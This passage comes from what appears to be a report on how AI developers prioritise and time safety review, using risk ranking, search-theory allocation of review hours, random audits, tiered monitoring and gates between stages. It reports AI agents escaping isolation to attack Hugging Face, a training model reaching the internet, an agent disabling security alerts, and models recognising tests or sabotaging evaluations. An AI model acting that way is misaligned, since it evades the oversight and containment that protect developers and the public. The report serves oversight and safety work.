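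Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost identical severity scores, yet the experts thought dangerous capabilities far more likely to cause a catastrophe. Averaging the severity levels hides this difference. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm, defined as 1 to 99 casualties, scores 3.0, the same as a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, whose expected toll could be half a million deaths. A developer that wants to prevent the worst outcomes should therefore rank risks by their chance of catastrophe and use the average only as a supplement. Even that ranking is imprecise, because the confidence intervals for neighbouring risks overlap heavily.

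The experts also expected safeguards to help with some risks more than others. Under business as usual, competitive dynamics tied for the highest mean severity. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7%, below environmental harm at 12% and unemployment and inequality at 11%. Saeri and colleagues described these mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by writing down which safeguards each score assumes.

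The study also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% chose the top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, which is about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had chosen at random. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. The difference may arise because experts graded severity only within their own fields, or because they cared about something that the severity scale left out.

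When experts graded how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, they agreed least in the middle of the scale. The researchers counted a consensus if 90% of the answers lay within one grade of the median. They found one in 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but in only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable", even though the test is easier to pass in the middle, where three of the five grades count as agreement, than at the top, where only two do. If severity grades follow the same pattern, a team can trust its panel to identify the few obvious dangers, but not to decide which mid-ranked risks fall just above the cutoff.

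Automated judges appear more consistent, at least on simple questions. Six AI models reviewed 282 verdicts from a CART run and agreed with the original pass or fail in 98.9% of their 1,692 reviews. They disagreed more about evidence and scores, especially when judging how well the target model expressed uncertainty. The audit compared scores for the quality of the target's answers, so it does not show that the judges would assign the same priority bands. Models trained on similar data may also miss the same problems, and Zhang and colleagues recommend human review before anyone makes absolute claims about safety.

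### The dispute over putting numbers on AI risk

Disagreement of this kind has led some researchers to call for explicit models of how harm occurs. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), which reports on an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends that developers express risk as an X% chance of Y harm wherever possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. A capability test may show that a model can write attack software, but not how much damage will follow or how much a safeguard would reduce it. With a common measure, a developer could compare spending $500,000 on a new refusal technique that cuts successful misuse by 10% with other uses of the money.

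Ziosi and colleagues describe how Murray and colleagues build such a model. They choose representative scenarios, break each into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and then use test results and expert judgement to estimate how AI changes the figures. They have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk. A much simplified version for the criminal hacker in the earlier example would be

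expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of passing the refusals × chance of going unnoticed × chance of breaching a target × loss per breach

With 1,000 attempts a year, chances of 10%, 20% and 5%, and a loss of $2 million per breach, the expected loss is $2 million a year. By comparing their estimates for each step, two experts can find out that they agree about the refusals and disagree about the monitoring, which a shared grade of "4" would conceal. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good place to start, because companies already report incidents and small attacks with AI will probably come before large ones.

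Critics object that no such records exist for events without precedent. Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of history makes the risk of loss of control hard to estimate, and that harms to human rights are hard to measure clearly by any method. They also cite earlier work by Cox and others on how a score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of risk or to distribute resources, both of which ranked review does. In the hacker example, if each of the three chances could be wrong by a factor of three, the yearly loss might be anywhere from about $74,000 to $54 million.

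The reply is that anyone who ranks by expected harm is already making assumptions about probability. Placing risk A above risk B implies that

probability of A ÷ probability of B > loss from B ÷ loss from A

In the example above, a stolen model would cost 1,250 times as much as tampered tests. A team that ranks tampering higher must therefore believe that it is more than 1,250 times as likely. If tampering has a 5% chance, the chance of theft must be below one in 25,000. Some members of the team may not realise that their ranking implies this until they put numbers on the risks.

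This reply refutes the idea that grades avoid unreliable probabilities, but it does not make the probabilities reliable. It also does not apply to a team that ranks by severity alone, though such a team would rank a one-in-ten danger the same as an equally severe one-in-a-million danger. Ranking requires less precise probabilities than critics fear. A team that cannot say whether theft has a 0.1% or 1% chance may still be confident that the chance exceeds one in 25,000, which is enough to rank theft above tampering.

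The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates have unacceptably wide error bars, and recommend that developers use a set of representative scenarios in those cases. The full scenario would mark the highest tier of risk, and partial versions would mark lower tiers. The EU's Code of Practice accepts risk estimates expressed as words, matrices, scores or numerical ranges. A developer can reasonably use numbers for cybercrime and scenarios for loss of control, but it should not merge the two into one list as though they were equally well founded.

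### Wide ranges and extreme worst cases

A best guess can be badly misleading when the range around it is wide. Suppose a team's best guess for each of two failures is a loss of about 100 working days. It is 90% sure that the first would take between 10 and 1,000 days, and the second between 1 and 10,000. If the losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples, the average loss is about 270 days for the first failure and about 5,000 for the second. Rare, enormous losses raise the average but leave the middle estimate at 100. A team that ranks by its best guesses would score the two failures equally, and would probably prioritise the one it understood better.

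A certain loss of ten days and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 days have the same expected harm. Ziosi and colleagues mention two measures from finance that can distinguish them. *Value at risk* at the 95% level is the loss that the outcome will not exceed in 95% of cases. It is ten days for the certain loss and zero for the gamble, so it misses the possible loss of 1,000 days. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, which is ten days for the certain loss and 200 for the gamble. Conditional value at risk suits safety work better, but the team has to estimate the worst cases, which it knows least about.

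Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer that would place a borderline risk in the higher tier. The buffer should grow with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. The EU Code also requires a margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and safeguards that attackers disable. In a ranking, a team can apply this idea by scoring each entry near the top of its plausible range. An entry then loses priority when evidence narrows its range, so the team has a reason to gather that evidence.

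Extreme worst cases can dominate a ranking by expected harm. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and anyone can add such an entry to the inventory without evidence. Before a team lets the worst case determine the rank, it should therefore ask for a description of how its own system could lead to the harm and where controls could prevent it. If the pathway is credible, the entry should keep a minimum priority however low its estimated likelihood, because an error in that estimate would have such severe consequences. The team can order the remaining entries by score and should record a tie where their ranges overlap.

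## Turning a ranking into hours of review

A team that has ranked its risks still has to decide how many hours of review each one gets. It should compare how much harm one more hour of review would avert on each risk, an amount that shrinks as the hours spent on that risk add up. Starting with the highest risk and working down the list until the hours run out ignores how much a reviewer can achieve on each one. A week on the largest risk may turn up nothing, even when an afternoon on the fourth-largest would expose a fault that an engineer can repair the same day.

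### How the chance of finding a failure grows

The mathematics comes from the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, when the US Navy had to divide limited search effort between areas of sea. Bernard Koopman described the results in a confidential report in 1946 and completed a public version, *The Theory of Search*, in 1957.

Engler's *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (1970) derives the chance of success for a searcher who follows a wandering path of length L over an area A and can see a target within a strip of width W. It divides the path into N short pieces, each crossing a random part of the area. Each piece has a chance of WL/(NA) of finding the target, so the chance that all of them miss is (1 − WL/(NA))^N. As N grows, this approaches exp(−WL/A), so the chance of success approaches 1 − exp(−WL/A). This is always below 100%, because a wandering searcher will sometimes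 search the same place twice.

A reviewer who reads through code and logs looking for a fault is in much the same position, so the formula carries over:

chance of finding the failure in t hours = 1 − exp(−at)

Here a is the detection rate, which for small values is roughly the chance of finding the failure in the first hour. At a rate of 0.05, twenty hours of review give a 63% chance of finding the failure, and forty hours give 86%. The second twenty hours add much less than the first because the reviewer will probably have found the failure by then.

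### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose a team has 100 hours for four risks. For a risk with expected harm H, and provided that someone fixes what the reviewer finds,

harm averted = H × (1 − exp(−at))

The slope of this curve is the marginal return, or the rate at which further work averts harm:

marginal return = H × a × exp(−at)

If another hour would avert two units of harm on one risk and one unit on another, the team gains a unit by moving an hour from the second to the first. It can keep gaining in this way until the returns are equal. In the best split, therefore, every risk that gets any hours has the same marginal return, λ. Solving for t gives the hours for each risk:

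t = ln(H × a ÷ λ) ÷ a

A risk gets no hours if even its initial return, H × a, is below λ. The team adjusts λ until the hours add up to 100, which in this example happens at about 0.65.

| Risk | Expected harm | Detection rate per hour | Initial return per hour | Best number of hours | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 43 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 31 | 47 |
| C | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 22 | 27 |
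| D | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A has the highest expected harm, but the first eight hours should all go to B. By then B's return has fallen to 2, the same as C's, and the team should divide its time between them. After about 36 hours both returns have fallen to 1, and it becomes worth starting on A and D. A team with only 36 hours should therefore spend none of them on A, its highest-ranked risk. Engler derives the same kind of threshold for searches at sea, where a region is not searched if its probability is too low for its size.

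| Way of dividing the time | Harm averted in 100 hours | Harm averted in 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 112 | 60 |
| In proportion to expected harm | 112 | 53 |
| Equal hours for each risk | 103 | 51 |
| Everything on A | 63 | 30 |

With 100 hours, the team gains about 40 units by splitting the hours equally instead of reviewing the highest risk first, and only about nine more by finding the best split. Allocating hours in proportion to expected harm does almost as well as the best split, even though it ignores detection rates. With 36 hours, the exact split matters more, because the proportional rule averts about an eighth less than the best split.

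Even the best split of 100 hours leaves 98 of the 210 units of expected harm in place. λ is the expected harm that one more hour of review would avert, about 0.65 units. If an hour of an engineer's time on a new safeguard would avert more than that, the team should build the safeguard instead of adding review hours.

The team does not need to know its total hours in advance. Koopman showed, as Engler explains, that if a search has found nothing and more effort becomes available, the best way to divide the total effort is the same as if the searcher had known the full amount from the start. After t hours of review that find nothing, a risk's expected harm has dropped to H × exp(−at), so the team can update its ranking and give the next hour to whichever risk now has the highest return.

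### When the estimates are wrong

The calculation depends on the team's beliefs about where failures are likely to be. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) distinguishes between the chance of success that a searcher calculates using such beliefs and the true chance, which depends on where the target actually is. A plan that maximises the calculated chance at every moment may have a lower true chance of success than another plan.

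Suppose one of two systems contains a single failure, the team is 80% sure it is in the first, and the detection rate in both is 0.05 per hour. The rule of equal marginal returns assigns the first 28 hours entirely to the first system. This gives the team a 75% chance of finding the failure if it is there and no chance if it is in the second system. Dividing the hours equally gives a 50% chance in either case. If the team's 80% estimate is right, the concentrated search is better, with an overall chance of 60%. But a small error in the estimate would remove this advantage, since the equal split is slightly better if the true figure is 65%.

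Hong also proves that the true chance of success approaches certainty as the search goes on, but this is of little use to reviewers who are short of time. The proof assumes that the target is somewhere on the searcher's map. The rule likewise allocates no hours to failures that nobody has listed, so a team has to set some aside for them.

When experts disagree, as they did in the study by Saeri and colleagues, analysts often average the experts' probabilities and make one plan from the result. Hong also gives examples in which it is better to work out the best plan for each expert and then combine the plans. This is not a general rule, but a team can easily try both methods and see whether the review hours differ much.

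Detection rates are another source of error. Hong assumes that the searcher knows them from physical laws or repeated tests, as a sonar operator might. A safety team rarely has such figures for its reviewers, though it could get a rough estimate by planting known faults and timing how long reviewers take to find them. Bodkin and colleagues describe two related proposals from Chan and colleagues. A developer could test whether its oversight would catch an AI system that it had instructed to sabotage experiments, and it could record how much review each defect had received and how long it went undetected.

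Rough estimates may be good enough. If the true detection rate for A in the 100-hour example were five times lower than the team believed, the team's plan would avert about 86 units, compared with 96 for the best possible plan. If the true rate were five times higher, the team's plan would still come within a tenth of a unit of the best one.

A more serious problem is that the exponential formula may have the wrong shape. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) accepted it as fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere, and extended the theory to other detection functions. Under the formula, the first minute of review is the most productive, but a reviewer who opens an unfamiliar training environment may need a day to understand it before finding anything. Bodkin and colleagues plan two weeks of onboarding for the auditors in their proposed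 pilot, then about 40 hours of auditors' time for each audit. A hundred hours would cover only two such audits, and dividing the time among four risks would leave every audit unfinished. When a review needs this much preparation, a team should either give a unit enough time for a thorough review or leave it until later.

The value of an hour of review also depends on how long its result remains valid. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of a model's behaviour, audits of the systems around it, such as logging and access control, and audits of governance. They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but cost the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest. They did not measure these differences, but the effect on priorities could be large. If two reviews each take 40 hours and avert ten units of harm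 per month while their results are valid, one that stays valid for a year averts six times as much harm per hour as one that stays valid for two months.

### Ranked and random targets

Unlike random review, both the ranking and the division of hours depend on someone's opinion of what is dangerous. The *comprehension audits* proposed by Bodkin and colleagues combine random review with review based on judged risk. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain the work without help from AI. The aim is to find out whether a laboratory's staff still understand what their AI agents produce.

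The auditors can carry out a limited number of audits in each period and have considerable discretion over what to audit. They may choose a contribution because it is important or novel, because they want to cover a particular part of the organisation, or because the records suggest that people barely looked at it. In a fictional example in the paper, colleagues had reviewed all of a team's code changes, but the auditors noticed that the team's output had tripled while review comments per line had fallen. When they questioned the team, its leader said that the software did not rank test runs that had stopped early. In fact, the code gave those runs a partial score, and nobody knew whether one had ever wrongly ranked first.

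Bodkin and colleagues also want some audits to be selected at random, either overall or within each unit so that every unit is represented. Auditors may drop a contribution they chose themselves if the risk looks low after some preparation, but they must complete any audit selected at random so that their opinions don't influence the random sample. The reports keep the two sets of results separate because a rise in failures among chosen targets could mean either that the work got worse or that auditors got better at choosing, whereas a rise among random targets is evidence about the work itself.

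The number of random audits needed follows from a short calculation. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits all miss the problem is (1 − f)^n. For a chance P of finding at least one failure,

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, and the formula extends them to rarer failures.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for 90% | Audits for 99% |
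|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If auditors recognised only 70% of failures, they would need 32 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding at least one at a 10% failure rate. If the laboratory had only 40 contributions in total, four of them bad, 17 audits would be enough, because each clean result makes the remaining contributions more likely to be bad.

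Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread problem. If staff no longer understood 25% of their work, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly detect it, and this gradual loss of understanding is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect. After 22 random audits without a failure, a developer can reject a failure rate of 10% or more with 90% confidence. The same result from auditing only the highest-ranked contributions would provide little evidence about the rest.

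Random review alone is too slow to find rare failures reliably. The planned pilot has two auditors completing about two audits a week, so they would need 22 years for a 90% chance of finding a failure that affects one contribution in a thousand. Targeting could help a great deal. If warning signs led auditors to contributions with a 5% failure rate when the overall rate was 1%, they would need 45 audits instead of 230 for the same chance of finding a failure.

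Warning signs may not work that well, and the best measurements of targeting come from other fields. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried their audits in a laboratory, and one purpose of the pilot is to test whether their proposed signs predict gaps in understanding. They warn that a stable record of human review does not show that people understood the work. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible for a developer to first set the number of random audits based on the failure rate it wants to detect, then spend the rest of its budget on ranked targets.

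### Checking everything with a cheap test first

A developer can also examine far more work than people could read by running automated checks before human review. In tiered review, a test that uses few resources covers everything, a more intensive test examines whatever the first one flags, and people see only the cases that remain. This finds more failures per hour of human review, but when failures are rare, most of what even an accurate test flags is a false alarm.

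Suppose a company's AI agents produce a million transcripts a month, of which 100 contain a real failure. A monitor flags 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. In general, if p is the share of transcripts with a real failure, r the share of those that the monitor flags and q its false alarm rate,

share of alerts that are real = r × p ÷ (r × p + q × (1 − p))

Here the monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. An automated investigator could then look more closely at the flagged transcripts, passing on 90% of the real failures and 2% of the false alarms.

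| What people read | Transcripts | Real failures among them | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 100 | 166,667 hours |
| Whatever the monitor flags | 10,089 | 90 | 1,682 hours |
| Whatever the investigator passes on | 281 | 81 | 47 hours |

With both the monitor and the investigator, a person finds a real failure about every 35 minutes. With the monitor alone, finding one would take nearly 19 hours, and readers who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may well start to dismiss alerts without much thought. Reviewers in the study by He and colleagues approved more changes without comment as the volume grew, which suggests that people might cope in a similar way here. However, the investigator misses nine of the 90 failures that the monitor caught.

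OpenAI has used tiered review on its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of work records from these agents in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read carefully. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out failures that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed.

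OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In effect, OpenAI covered the highest risks first and did not monitor the lower-ranked evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for any use of tools by Astra.

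OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computation used to run the models. The figure varies substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute the system uses overall. The estimate also excludes the time people spend answering alerts.

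OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The layer that is cheapest to run uses small classifiers to examine a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sets them to catch as many risks as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI skips the classifiers for its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, so the AI reviewer checks all of that work.

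All the evidence on how well the new system performs comes from OpenAI. In a replay of the Hugging Face attack, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they had broken into Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that no independent validation of this test has appeared. A system rebuilt after an attack should catch the same attack, so a real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine the case three minutes later.

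The first layer of review also limits what later layers can find. In the example, the monitor misses ten failures, and reviewers will not find them by spending more hours on its alerts. OpenAI therefore sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its classifiers do not flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unknown forms of misbehaviour.

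In the example, such a sample would contain about 49,500 transcripts, with only a 40% chance of including any of the ten missed failures. If the monitor missed a whole class of failure that occurred 1,000 times a month, the sample would contain about 50 cases. Like random audits, such a sample is much better at exposing common problems than rare ones. It can also overload the people at the end of the process. If the automated investigator wrongly passed on 2% of the sample, they would receive about 990 false alarms a month on top of the 281 transcripts they already had to read.

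## Dividing review between training, internal use and release

A reviewer who reads a training environment's scoring code before a training run can save the team weeks of work, but after the run can do little more than explain what went wrong. A developer therefore has to decide when reviewers examine a model, as well as how many hours they spend on each risk.

### How the cost of one flaw grows

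In the environment where a model repairs faulty programs, the scoring software might count the tests that fail and give a reward when the count is zero. The count is also zero if the program crashes before any test starts, so the model may learn that causing a crash is easier than repairing the fault.

| When someone notices the flaw | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| While designing the environment | Add a line that checks whether all the tests ran |
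| During the training run | Stop the run, correct the scoring and return to a copy of the model saved before the habit appeared |
| During evaluation | Retrain the model from such a copy and repeat the evaluations |
| During internal deployment | Do all of that, and check the code the model has written for the company |
| After release | Do all of that, replace the model and warn customers about the work it did for them |

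Correcting the scoring software is enough only before training begins. After that, the model has learned the habit, and further training may teach it to hide the habit instead of dropping it.

This difference in cost shows when an early review is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an environment has a serious flaw and d the chance that a reviewer would find it. The review pays for itself if

p × d × (cost of a late fix − cost of an early fix) > cost of the review

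A late fix took forty working days in the earlier example. If an early fix takes half a day, the review takes one day and d is 80%, the team should review every environment with more than about a 3% chance of a serious flaw. If monitoring during the run would reliably catch the habit early enough for the fix to take only ten days, the threshold rises to about 13%. Good monitoring reduces the number of environments that people need to read beforehand. Any harm outside the company would lower both thresholds.

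### What reviewers can see at each stage

While a team is designing an environment, reviewers cannot yet observe a new model, but they can check the data, the scoring rules and the connections to other systems. Old connections are easy to overlook. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut many of the routes its models might use to reach the internet during training and testing, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. In October 2026 OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models with no internet access.

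During training, reviewers can see misbehaviour develop. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company counts the signs of misbehaviour its monitors flag at successive steps of a reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. If the count rises, the company may change or pause the run. Reviewers can also compare the count with recent changes to the training to look for a cause, which is much harder once the run is over.

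Evaluations give cleaner comparisons, because every model faces the same tasks. But they mostly cover failures already seen, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Tests can also understate how well a model behaves. In an OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

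An evaluation can also do harm itself, so it may need a review before it starts. During a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI resumed most evaluation activity about two months after reporting the incident.

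Internal deployment reveals failures that few people would think to test for. During ordinary work, one OpenAI user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts.

Problems discovered late at this stage can be especially hard to fix, because models now help to build their successors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or introduce vulnerabilities into research software. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, yet weaken the safety measures for later models. Retraining the first model would not repair those measures, so the developer would have to trace everything that depended on its work.

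Some problems found late take less work to handle. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that its models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. It adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, and thezvi says this partly mitigated the problem. A developer can also limit who may use a capability without changing the model. A team should therefore concentrate its early review on flaws that training would build into the model or that other work would inherit, and can leave many access rules until later.

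After release, a developer sees far more users and tasks, so rare failures have more chances to appear, though some will have hurt someone before the developer finds them. OpenAI reuses this evidence by having a new model continue a fixed set of past conversations with identifying details removed. Findings from one model's release can then inform the pre-release review of the next. In these tests, a model may still detect that the situation is artificial if a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers.

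### Why review gathered before release

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how AI companies traditionally checked before release whether a model would produce harmful content or give dangerous instructions. This made sense for a chatbot that could do little until customers used it, and the launch gave reviewers a clear deadline. However, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that three developers' policies typically also scheduled evaluations during training and after deployment.

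The strongest obligations still came close to launch, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Companies may also rush reviews at that stage. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

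The case for moving review earlier is that models can have more access inside a company than they would after release. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese news site IT Home. A customer would rarely have comparable access to the company's own systems. Safeguards may also be weaker before release. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face lacked the usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside a closed test area.

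On 12 October 2026, AISI warned that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that risks emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on the institute's three years of testing frontier models. AISI wants to help developers agree on good practice that could later become technical standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements.

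In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already noted that new risks can appear while companies are developing a model, as well as when they deploy it. By October 2026 there had been real incidents during development, including AISI's own. Written commitments still leave companies a lot of room. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, says the company's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which does not commit it to an assessment at any particular stage of development.

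Outside reviewers have begun to examine models during training and internal use. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors to do this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while the research company Goodfire will analyse models as they train. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

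### Gates between stages

OpenAI set out its current scheme on 18 November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

1. During research, the company relies mainly on containment. It trains and tests the model in isolated environments, because it does not yet know how the model will behave.
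2. During internal deployment, staff give the model real work and much wider access. Containment can do less, so the company relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring.
3. During external deployment, it also has to protect against deliberate misuse and misaligned behaviour among a very large number of users.

At the first gate, reviewers decide whether they know enough about the model to loosen its containment. A capability test alone can't settle this, because whether a model is safe to use also depends on how reliably it behaves. The scheme also depends on containment holding until that review. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models, so someone needs to review the research environment before the model enters it.

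OpenAI had already proposed a further check within the first stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI would use them well before deployment, when deciding whether to continue a training run.

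The plan of Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four outside assessors, gives an idea of how such an argument might work. A six-person team will spend four months looking for evidence on four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

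Each claim needs different evidence. A reviewer would read training records for the first claim and logs of staff use for the third. If the logs were incomplete, the third claim would be unproven even if nobody had seen a problem. In a safety case, the developer must supply the evidence before work can continue, whereas in an ordinary review, work continues unless a reviewer finds a fault.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow. It is still working on a framework to codify these practices. Without a stated standard of proof, the people who want the training run to continue could accept a weak argument.

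In October 2026, three US agencies recommended a similar gate in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under the guidance, organisations should start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The gate therefore also applies to evaluations, which a developer might otherwise treat only as a source of evidence.

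### Trigger points and the gaps between them

A gate comes at a planned change of stage, but a model can gain a dangerous ability partway through a stage. A trigger point starts a review when a measured quantity reaches a preset value. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, used training compute as that quantity. According to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled.

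Testing each time compute doubles suits the early part of a run better than the end. Suppose a run lasts 64 days, uses compute at a steady rate and has its first test after one day. The next tests come on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. An ability that appears on day 33 would go unnoticed for 31 days, when the model is at its most capable. Weekly tests would require nine evaluations instead of seven, but leave no gap longer than a week.

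If a model is tested each time total compute grows by a factor of k, it may have an untested ability for up to 1 − 1/k of all the compute used by the next test. That share is half if compute doubles between tests, two-thirds if it triples and four-fifths if it grows fivefold.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected to the wider spacing between tests that Anthropic used at the time. It pointed out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the user's request, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Something else might change the risk within a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling would mean at least two tests within a fivefold increase, giving reviewers a chance to see the ability developing.

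Testing more often takes more resources unless some of the tests are light. The EU's Code of Practice provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points alongside its fuller assessments. A developer could run automated tests overnight and call in specialists only if a score jumped. Whether a full review took place would then depend on the automated tests, as in the tiered monitoring described earlier, so some random specialist checks would still be useful.

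Review triggers based on compute also miss changes in how a model is deployed, such as new access to the internet. Triggers for new tools, permissions or groups of users would catch these changes. OpenAI already bases some rules on capability, such as its stricter monitoring of all tool use by Astra, but these rules depend on the company measuring the capability correctly and in time.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds at which developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared measure would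 make it harder for a company to choose whichever test postpones its own review. But perplexity does not reflect changes in what a model can access, such as when it is given a new password, so OpenAI sensibly wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

### Comparing gates, triggers and continuous review

Continuous review, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs, covers the time between gates and triggers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this monitoring let staff investigate the September breach while the run was still under way. A gate at the end would have revealed the breach much later, and only if the records were good enough to show it.

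| Way of timing review | Main cost | Delay to the work | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | Many hours of expert time at a few points | Work waits for the decision | Changes made after the gate, and failures that appear only in use |
| Trigger point | An evaluation each time the condition is met | Short if the evaluation is light | Changes between triggers, and anything the trigger does not measure |
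| Continuous review | Computing power throughout, and staff to answer alerts | Little until an alert stops the work | Behaviour that monitors do not recognise, and poor decisions about design |

These methods work best together. A monitor can alert staff at any hour, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to start a training run. A gate suits that decision, but its reviewers can only consider evidence that someone has collected. A developer that can run only one gate should probably place it before its largest training run, when a design flaw is still easy to fix and many of the small experiments that would otherwise need review have already ended.

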